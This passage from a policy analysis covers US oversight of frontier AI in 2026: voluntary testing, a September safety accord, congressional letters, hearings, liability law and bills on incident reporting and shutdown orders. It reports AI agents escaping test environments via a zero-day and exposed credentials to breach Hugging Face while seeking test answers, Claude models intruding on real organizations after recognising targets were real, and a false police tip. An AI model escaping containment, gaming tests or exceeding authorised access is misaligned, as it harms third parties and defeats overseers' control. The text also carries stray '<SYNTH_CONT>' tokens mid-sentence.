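Only Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum answered directly. He said testing needs expertise inside government and praised what CAISI had built up. His organization's members include companies whose models CAISI tests, so they may prefer a familiar partner to a regulator, but he was probably right about expertise. Treasury knows the banks and CISA works with every infrastructure sector, but neither has CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models. CAISI could run the tests while CISA passes the findings to operators. Legis1 reported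 that no committee vote on a bill was scheduled.

The framework did not settle who was in charge. In August no single official led the work; National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading it together, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A company that received conflicting instructions would not know whose to follow.

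### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and six companies agreed to a second set of voluntary commitments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the White House's later announcement listed SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Unlike the June order, which concerns testing a particular model, the accord concerns how a company runs itself.

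The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, the White House published dates after the task force met with the companies. The list below comes from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

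| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

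Congress can easily check some of these promises, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but judging the quality of the audit is much harder. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments involves publishing their findings. The standards are also internal, so each company could set its own minimum and then pass an audit against it.

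The accord would be more useful to infrastructure operators if auditors examined how companies contain their agents during testing and whom they notify when one escapes. The companies could agree to this without waiting for Congress. As of early December, no agency can fine a signatory for missing a deadline, and the deadlines do not apply to developers that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon.

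### The senators' letters

Republican Senator Todd Young of Indiana wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on September 24, five days before the accord. Young asked for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts about AI threats, and warned that AI-enabled attacks could target hospitals and power grids, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026).

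This request was modest, since officials were already meeting developers about the testing framework and the July coordination group was supposed to bring in essential services. Young's letter matters more as a sign that concern about the administration's approach had spread beyond Democrats. Talks at the National Security Council could help officials understand a threat earlier, but they would be private, so a hospital would still depend on someone to pass on the warning.

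Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, made more detailed requests. On October 13 they wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, and to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* sets out what they wanted:

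- faster work on federal AI safety and security standards, with enough money and technical staff for CAISI (by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence);
- the capacity for CAISI, the Energy Department and its National Laboratories to test advanced models independently, alongside qualified outside testers.

The senators also called for auditing and for using AI in defense. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. That count probably mixes serious incidents with trivial ones, so it is a poor measure of how often models endanger anyone. But it suggests that companies need help sorting through the incidents, which outside testers could provide.

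*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) described the letter as urging mandatory standards and testing. The committee's summary instead stresses capacity, which a voluntary program would need just as much. Involving the National Laboratories is a good idea whether testing is mandatory or voluntary, because they already have powerful computers and staff with security clearances, and would not have to compete with CISA for its diminished workforce.

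Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on November 17, after outages had disrupted banks, flights and technology companies. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that the senators warned that defenses "are not keeping pace" and that testing and installing a patch across connected systems can take weeks or months. The senators also said several banks had complained that they could not tell whether an AI agent accessing an account was working for the customer or had gone rogue. *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) linked the letter to the outages, although the Associated Press reported that month that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack.

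The banks' problem shows why testing models before release is not enough. Even if a model passed every government test, thousands of customers' agents running on it could log in to a bank, and the bank would have no reliable way to check who sent each one. A common method of identifying agents would help, and bank supervisors would be better placed than the NSA to require it.

It is unclear whether the White House formally answered any of these letters. The December deadlines are a step toward the auditing that Cantwell and Rounds wanted, but the companies, not the government, will choose the auditors. Neither senator can compel a fuller answer alone, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, could issue a subpoena without Democratic consent.

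### Few Senate hearings

The Senate appears to have held few public hearings on AI-enabled attacks in 2026. A Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help" on March 3, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. It featured industry witnesses on healthcare, manufacturing and robotics, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*.

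On July 30 another Commerce subcommittee met to discuss AI and telecommunications. Cantwell argued there that federal agencies and the National Laboratories must take the lead in testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing titled *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) over a year before Mythos. Public calendars may understate the Intelligence Committee's work, much of which takes place in closed sessions.

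The most relevant hearing, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), took place on September 30, the day after the accord. The subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held the hearing, which was about attacks by AI agents. Researchers, legal scholars and security experts discussed how rogue agents could drive future cyberattacks and how the law might hold developers liable, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

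Senators have therefore relied mostly on letters, while the House cybersecurity subcommittee has built a longer public record. A Senate hearing with Clayton and the NSA director could establish who runs the testing program and which companies have joined. Officials could answer both questions without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

AI companies disagree about mandatory testing. According to Gao, Anthropic wants mandatory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard that replaces state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on open models because they say such models strengthen competition and defense.

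These positions tend to suit the companies' businesses. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and a large lab such as Anthropic can afford tests that might strain a smaller competitor's budget. The positions may still be right, but Congress should not treat one big developer's support for a rule as proof that it would be cheap for everyone.

The best argument for voluntary testing is speed. The administration produced a framework in 60 days, while a federal rule can take years. Developers also know their models better than officials do, and may share more with a partner than with a regulator. Cable's point about access is weaker, because a month-long test would only delay wide access. Compulsory testing would not affect models that Chinese developers release from China.

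The best argument for mandatory testing is that a voluntary program cannot test the models of a developer that refuses to take part. A law could also protect companies. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued that the United States lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models, and that a framework limited to closed models concentrates the uncertainty on a few companies, TechCentral.ie reported. In June, Anthropic faced compulsion without published criteria or a clear way to appeal, which supports his first point.

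A narrow legal duty would be better than the current arrangement. Congress could require developers to notify the government before releasing any model, open-weight or closed, above a certain level of hacking ability, and to allow a short test. The law could let experts set and update the details of the test, and give companies written reasons and access to a court if officials block a release. Several bills would create versions of this system.

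Mandatory testing would also need a deadline for the government. Without one, an understaffed CAISI could delay useful models for months, including ones that hospitals and utilities want for their own defense. Letting developers release a model once the deadline passes, unless officials have identified a specific danger, would give Congress a reason to fund the testers properly.

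## The Hugging Face breach and who answers for an AI agent's intrusion

Testing a model for hacking ability can cause an intrusion. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI (2026), all the evidence suggests that the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

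The breach quickly became a reason for Congress to act. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that a House caucus on AI safety cited the breach at its launch on November 19, when it had 26 members, seven of them Republicans. The breach also raised a legal problem that Congress has not solved, because American computer crime law assumes that a person decided to break in.

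### How the breach came to light

OpenAI runs these tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Starting on July 8, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the environment's controls by exploiting a zero-day in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and took over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between July 11 and 13. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

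A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that around 700 agents took part, according to PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not whose system it was. When its staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI had assessed, and ran it on their own servers. A hospital under attack could face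 the same problem, so any restriction on Chinese models in critical infrastructure should come with an American substitute or an exception for emergencies.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the same third-party software and took the software offline. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on July 7, a day before agents found another way out. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

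| | Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Three other organizations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11–13 | Earliest in April |
| Developer found it | Alert on July 19, linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 24 |
| Victim learned of it | By July 16, from its own monitoring | From July 27, when Anthropic began notifying them |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | July 30 |

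### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, had left them connected.

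The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke in but stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better but rightly cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

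Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. They might never have found out if OpenAI had not disclosed its own breach. A wider search in September covered four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

On October 9, Anthropic reported milder behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

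In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have had wide discretion over when to tell anyone. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that the law might not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Both companies published detailed accounts, and Anthropic's came from a voluntary search. But a victim's chance of learning about a breach should not depend on whether a developer decides to look for it.

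### The December 2 hearing

Two House Oversight subcommittees took up the incidents on December 2 at a hearing called House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). One covers cybersecurity and the other economic growth, energy policy and regulation. Four witnesses testified:

- Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
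- Morgan Plummer, a vice president at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation;
- Nick Leiserson, who runs the cybersecurity center at the Institute for Security and Technology;
- Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, the threat intelligence and consulting arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Democrats wanted new duties for AI companies. Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said developers could not claim that their models were "too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own systems (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Democrats also promised investigations once the new Congress meets in January. Plummer asked for mandatory testing, incident reports and access for independent evaluators, which several pending bills would provide.

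Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws, such as those against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers, fall short before writing new ones. He also doubted the value of a rule that takes two or three years to develop, since the technology would probably look entirely different by then. This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but it is weaker against a general duty to contain a dangerous agent or notify its victims, because those duties would still make sense if the models changed.

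Chilson agreed with Burlison about using existing law, but he did not think the companies were blameless. He said the breach and others like it "trace back to human decisions," since people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. The law could require those people to take reasonable care. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson was also open to a new duty to mitigate grave risks from frontier AI if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm. He and Plummer therefore disagreed partly about what to do first.

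The other two witnesses spoke more about defense. Leiserson warned that without a working federal reporting rule, officials would see incidents only through a "soda straw." He also argued that the government must help organizations that cannot afford to respond to attacks. Congress needed to "shore up our institutions," according to a summary of his testimony in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026). Rubin said attacks now produce too much data, too quickly, for people to handle alone, and wanted security teams to use AI that detects and stops intrusions by itself. Palo Alto Networks sells such products. His proposal would also lead AI to take drastic action on networks more often, which is the danger behind the June hearing's unanswered question about a city's water supply.

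Burlison's question is a good one, and the July incidents provide facts to test it on.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. The basic offense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, and victims can sue.

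OpenAI's agents plainly lacked authorization and obtained information, but it is hard to prove that anyone intended this. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice targets inside an isolated environment and set up controls to keep them there. Anthropic's staff told Claude to break into a fictional company and believed Claude could reach nothing else.

*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), suggests another route. One clause of the act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage." A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to disable a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it any path to an outside network. That might well be true, but recklessness in this clause applies to the damage, while the access must still be intentional. OpenAI would surely dispute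 that the access was intentional.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite are weak because both defendants released their software deliberately and, although they didn't intend the damage, hadn't tried to keep the software away from the victims' machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student who had released a program to enter other people's computers. It spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that Porsche had sent and that had damaged a customer's car.

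Prosecutors would have a better case if they could show that someone at OpenAI knew agents were breaking into outside systems and let them continue. The public record does not show this. The warnings in May and June concerned OpenAI's own network and unauthorized internet access, and OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it ended. A grand jury or a congressional committee could subpoena emails and chat logs, which might contain evidence that someone knew.

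The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks one of the most important factual questions may be whether an agent understood that it was acting on real systems. On that test, Opus 4.7 looks worse than the model that stopped. But a company's criminal intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and no court has decided that a model's reasoning can substitute for their intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* argues that negligent supervision is not enough to convict people under laws requiring knowing or willful misconduct. It also argues that courts are unlikely to let prosecutors hold people vicariously liable for an agent's crimes, because of due process concerns.

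Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under the same act. It would need to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and investigating the breach and rebuilding its machines almost certainly cost more than that. But it would also have to prove the underlying violation, including that the access was intentional. The act also bars claims for negligent software design, which could give OpenAI a second defense.

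President Trump's June order can direct more prosecutors to AI hacking cases but cannot change what they must prove. In partial answer to Burlison's question, the CFAA works against a criminal who uses an agent to break in, but probably not against a company that loses control of its agent.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack, Johnson reports. This could close the gap, but much would depend on the mental state Congress required. If prosecutors still had to prove intent, the change would achieve little. If they did not have to prove anything about what the company knew, Anthropic could have faced charges over incidents it found by voluntarily searching its own records, and other companies would have a strong reason not to search.

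Recklessness would be a better standard. A company would be guilty if it knew of a serious risk that an agent would escape and ran the test anyway without adequate controls. Prosecutors would then focus on OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 and ask what the people who made it knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI would point to the fixes it had made on July 5 and 6.

The offense should also apply to whoever runs the agent, who may not be the developer. If a utility's contractor downloads an open-weight model and deploys it carelessly, the company that trained the model may be on another continent and know nothing about it. The CFAA lets victims sue over most violations that cause enough loss, so a new offense would let them sue without having to prove that anyone meant to break in.

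### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Chilson called it the main existing tool against AI developers with poor security. Only the FTC can enforce it, so neither Hugging Face nor its users could sue under it.

To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC does not need to prove intent, which makes Section 5 better suited than the CFAA to cases where an agent acts outside its operator's control. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could use this power against the Wyndham hotel chain over weak data security.

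The FTC's main difficulty here would be showing consumer injury. Wyndham had lost its guests' payment card details. In July, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and was still checking whether customer data was affected. Most of the known harm fell on Hugging Face. The FTC could argue that the next escape was *likely* to hurt consumers, since a hacking agent with internet access might get into a hospital's records instead. That seems reasonable, but a court would want evidence of how likely such harm was.

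Deception requires a misleading claim or omission that would matter to a reasonable consumer. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that American authorities have already pursued companies for misrepresenting their security before a breach. If a developer had told customers before July that its test environments were sealed, the FTC could compare that promise with the internal warnings. But few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased models, so the FTC might struggle to show that the promise mattered to them.

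Even a successful FTC case might not cost a developer much at first, because the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can obtain an order that controls the company's future conduct, often for 20 years, and seek fines if the company violates that order. An order requiring outside checks of OpenAI's test environments would probably protect future victims better than a one-time fine.

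States may act sooner. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Many state consumer protection laws resemble Section 5 but allow penalties for a first violation, and states also have their own computer crime laws.

### Negligence

A negligence suit best fits Chilson's argument about human decisions. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to act with reasonable care, and caused it a kind of harm the law compensates. It would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in.

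The warnings before the July breach are the best evidence against OpenAI. An agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential as early as May 13, and other agents used six more on May 26 to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting these incidents to the breach, and its report does not show that managers knew about them at the time. But its staff knew by July 5 that agents had taken over the software separating the agents from the internet. A jury could easily conclude that an escape was foreseeable and that two days of repairs were not enough.

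OpenAI would answer that it had several layers of protection and that its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's product. It could also blame Hugging Face for the weaknesses in its own systems and blame the users who had left credentials on the open web. In most states, a court can divide responsibility among everyone at fault.

A case over Anthropic's incidents would probably be easier to prove. Its models did not need a zero-day, because the connection was open and nobody had checked it. Anthropic wrote that validating internet access before the tests and monitoring them in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend. Of the two, an operational failure is easier to show in court. Irregular would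 share some of the blame, depending on who was supposed to check the connection.

Anthropic has since built a system that detects escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence, so building the system did not hurt the company's legal position. But other developers now know such a system is possible. If one runs a similar test without it next year, a plaintiff could cite Anthropic's system as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

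Victims may not need to understand how a model works internally to win in court. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can infer fault from the circumstances when a self-driving car runs a red light. A hacking agent that breaks into a stranger's network looks similar. Lior thought the leading AI labs were often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

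The larger obstacle to a negligence claim is that courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether corrupted data or a rebuilt server counts as property damage. Negligence law therefore works best after someone has been physically hurt, for example because an agent stopped a hospital's ventilators.

Hugging Face may also be reluctant to sue. It has worked closely with OpenAI since the breach, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating. If the best-known victim doesn't sue, judges may not get to rule on these questions for years.

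### Contract

On July 17, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible for the breach, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Because OpenAI was a customer, Hugging Face could argue that it broke Hugging Face's terms of service. Hugging Face would have to prove that the terms covered what the agents did, that the agents broke them, and how much this cost. It would not normally need to prove intent or carelessness.

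OpenAI could argue that the claim fails because the agents got in with other users' credentials, so it was not using the service under its own agreement. Even if the claim succeeded, the contract might limit the damages. Business contracts often cap them, sometimes at the amount the customer paid in the previous year, which could be a small part of the cost of a breach this size.

Most victims would have no contract to rely on. Lowenstein Sandler describes the agents' targets as third parties "outside the contractual chain," and the organizations that Claude broke into seem to fit that description. A water utility that an agent reached by chance while looking for test answers would be in the same position, even if it had never bought an AI product. Contracts will still determine how a developer and its testing partner divide the costs, which gives Anthropic and Irregular a reason to specify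 in future agreements who checks the internet connection.

### When a defensive AI shuts off a city's water

In June, Representative Delia Ramirez asked about a different kind of failure, in which a defensive AI system wrongly cuts off a city's water. Her question went unanswered. Suppose the city runs the utility and bought the system from a security vendor, which built it on another company's model. The system mistakes routine maintenance for an attack and locks the operators out of the pumps. Water pressure drops, and a dialysis clinic has to turn patients away.

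| Law | City | Vendor | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | No claim, since the computers are its own | Almost certainly no claim, since the city let the system in | Almost certainly no claim, since it meant no damage |
| Section 5 | Unlikely target for the FTC | Possible case if it exaggerated the system's safety or skipped basic safeguards | Possible case if it made misleading claims about such uses |
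| Negligence | Possible claim, though immunity or damage caps may apply | Probably the best claim for an injured resident | Weaker claim unless it knew of the fault and gave no warning |
| Contract | Service terms probably limit residents' claims | The city's best claim, up to any cap on damages | The vendor may have a claim, but the city probably does not |

The CFAA hardly applies, because this is an accident with an authorized system. Hawley's proposal would not help either, since nobody hacked anything. The FTC could investigate the vendor and perhaps stop it from selling an unsafe product, but this would not compensate the clinic.

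An injured patient would probably sue the city first. Many states let people sue a city over its water service more easily than over policing or firefighting, though often with short deadlines and a limit on damages. The city might still have immunity for a policy decision, such as whether to buy an autonomous system. It would have more trouble defending a failure to train operators to override the system.

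The vendor is the most promising defendant because it decided which actions the system could take alone and could have required a person's approval before anything affected the pumps. Vendors that sell autonomous tools without adequate guardrails may face claims for defective design or failure to warn, according to the law firm Shumaker's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker*. Shumaker lists approval steps for sensitive actions and emergency shutoffs among the safeguards that lawyers would examine, and a vendor that offered neither would have difficulty defending itself before a jury.

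The 1928 New York case *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* would help the vendor, however. A warehouse burned down after a water company failed to supply enough pressure to the hydrants, and the state's highest court rejected the owner's suit. The company had promised the water to the city, and the court was unwilling to make it liable to every resident who might need some. Not every state follows that decision, and residents could also argue that an AI system that actively locks out the operators has done something worse than fail to supply a benefit.

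The model's developer is less directly connected to the harm. It may not have known that its model was protecting a water plant, and its terms may have prohibited that use without human supervision. Its responsibility would grow if it had marketed the model for infrastructure defense, or had seen it make the same mistake elsewhere and told nobody. In either case, the city would need records of the model's inputs and why it acted, and the vendor or the developer might hold those records.

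An AI system can also make the opposite mistake and do nothing when it detects a real attack. If a vendor can lose a lawsuit for shutting off the water but not for missing an intruder, it will build a system that rarely acts. That may be right for the pumps, where a mistaken shutdown can hurt people within hours, but wrong for the billing computers, which the AI could safely disconnect for a night. Before buying the product, a city should decide how readily it should act on each of the city's systems. The contract should state which actions need an operator's approval, how the staff can take back control, who keeps the records, and who pays for each kind of mistake.

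## Bills to require testing, incident reports and shutdown powers

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to disclose that their agents had broken into other organizations. Four proposals in Congress would limit that discretion. The FRONTIER Act and a House "kill switch" bill both appeared in the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, followed in the autumn. As of December 5, 2026, none is law, and bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

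FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI have a similar structure, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each bill would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and what a developer must show before release.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte, 2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. They took the bill from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, in only seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

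Trahan announced an updated version of the bill on November 19, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and some deadlines and amounts may be different in the updated version. The July text sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

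| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
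| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed outside organization to assess its safety practices, with a report at least every six months |

These duties apply only to whoever trained the model. If a contractor at a water utility loses control of an agent built on a downloaded model, the contractor doesn't have to report it. This is a serious gap for critical infrastructure, because most utilities and hospitals will run agents on models that someone else trained.

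### What developers would have to report

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The July text defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight;
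- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July breach killed nobody and almost certainly cost far less than $1 billion, so whether OpenAI would have had to report it depends mostly on the meaning of "loss of control," which the bill does not define. OpenAI could argue that its staff could have stopped the test at any time. Hugging Face could answer that agents roaming another company's systems for three days were plainly out of control. Hugging Face would have the better argument, but Congress should define the term so that companies don't have to litigate its meaning.

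The definition also determines when the 72 hours begin. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so a report would have been due on July 23, two days after the company publicly disclosed the incident. But OpenAI had known since July 5 that agents had taken over the software separating them from the internet. If that counted as loss of control, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems. Officials could then have asked why OpenAI had already resumed its tests.

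If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports sent to Commerce. The bill's worst omission is that it does not require a developer to tell the victim, the victim's regulator or CISA. A hospital that doesn't know an agent has stolen its passwords won't know to change them. The bill also requires the under secretary to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Congress would get only anonymized totals once a year, starting by January 2028.

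A developer that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A report 30 days late could cost $30 million, at most 0.6% of three years' revenue for a company in the top tier. Such a company would probably worry more about the public embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the fine.

### How a shutdown order would work

FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to models like the one that carried out most of the July breach, a research model OpenAI never meant to release.

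The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

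Courts could not review an order until it was final, except on constitutional claims. A model could therefore be offline for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, compared with the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline in June. But Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and a chance to contest it.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action taken outside the procedure, which makes the bill a good response to the senators who asked in August about informal requests backed by the threat of export controls. But it leaves a large loophole, because the government could cite a lesser national security concern, as it may have done with Fable 5, and keep using export controls.

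An order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep running it.

The Secretary would have to send each order within three days to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the two Judiciary committees. Neither chamber's homeland security committee is among the recipients.

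### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the kill switch bill

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can withhold approval | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halts |
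| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

MONITOR is a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, even though the June order bars using its voluntary tests to create a mandatory license. An open license with published criteria and an appeal would improve on the current arrangement, but it would also make every release depend on how quickly the regulator worked.

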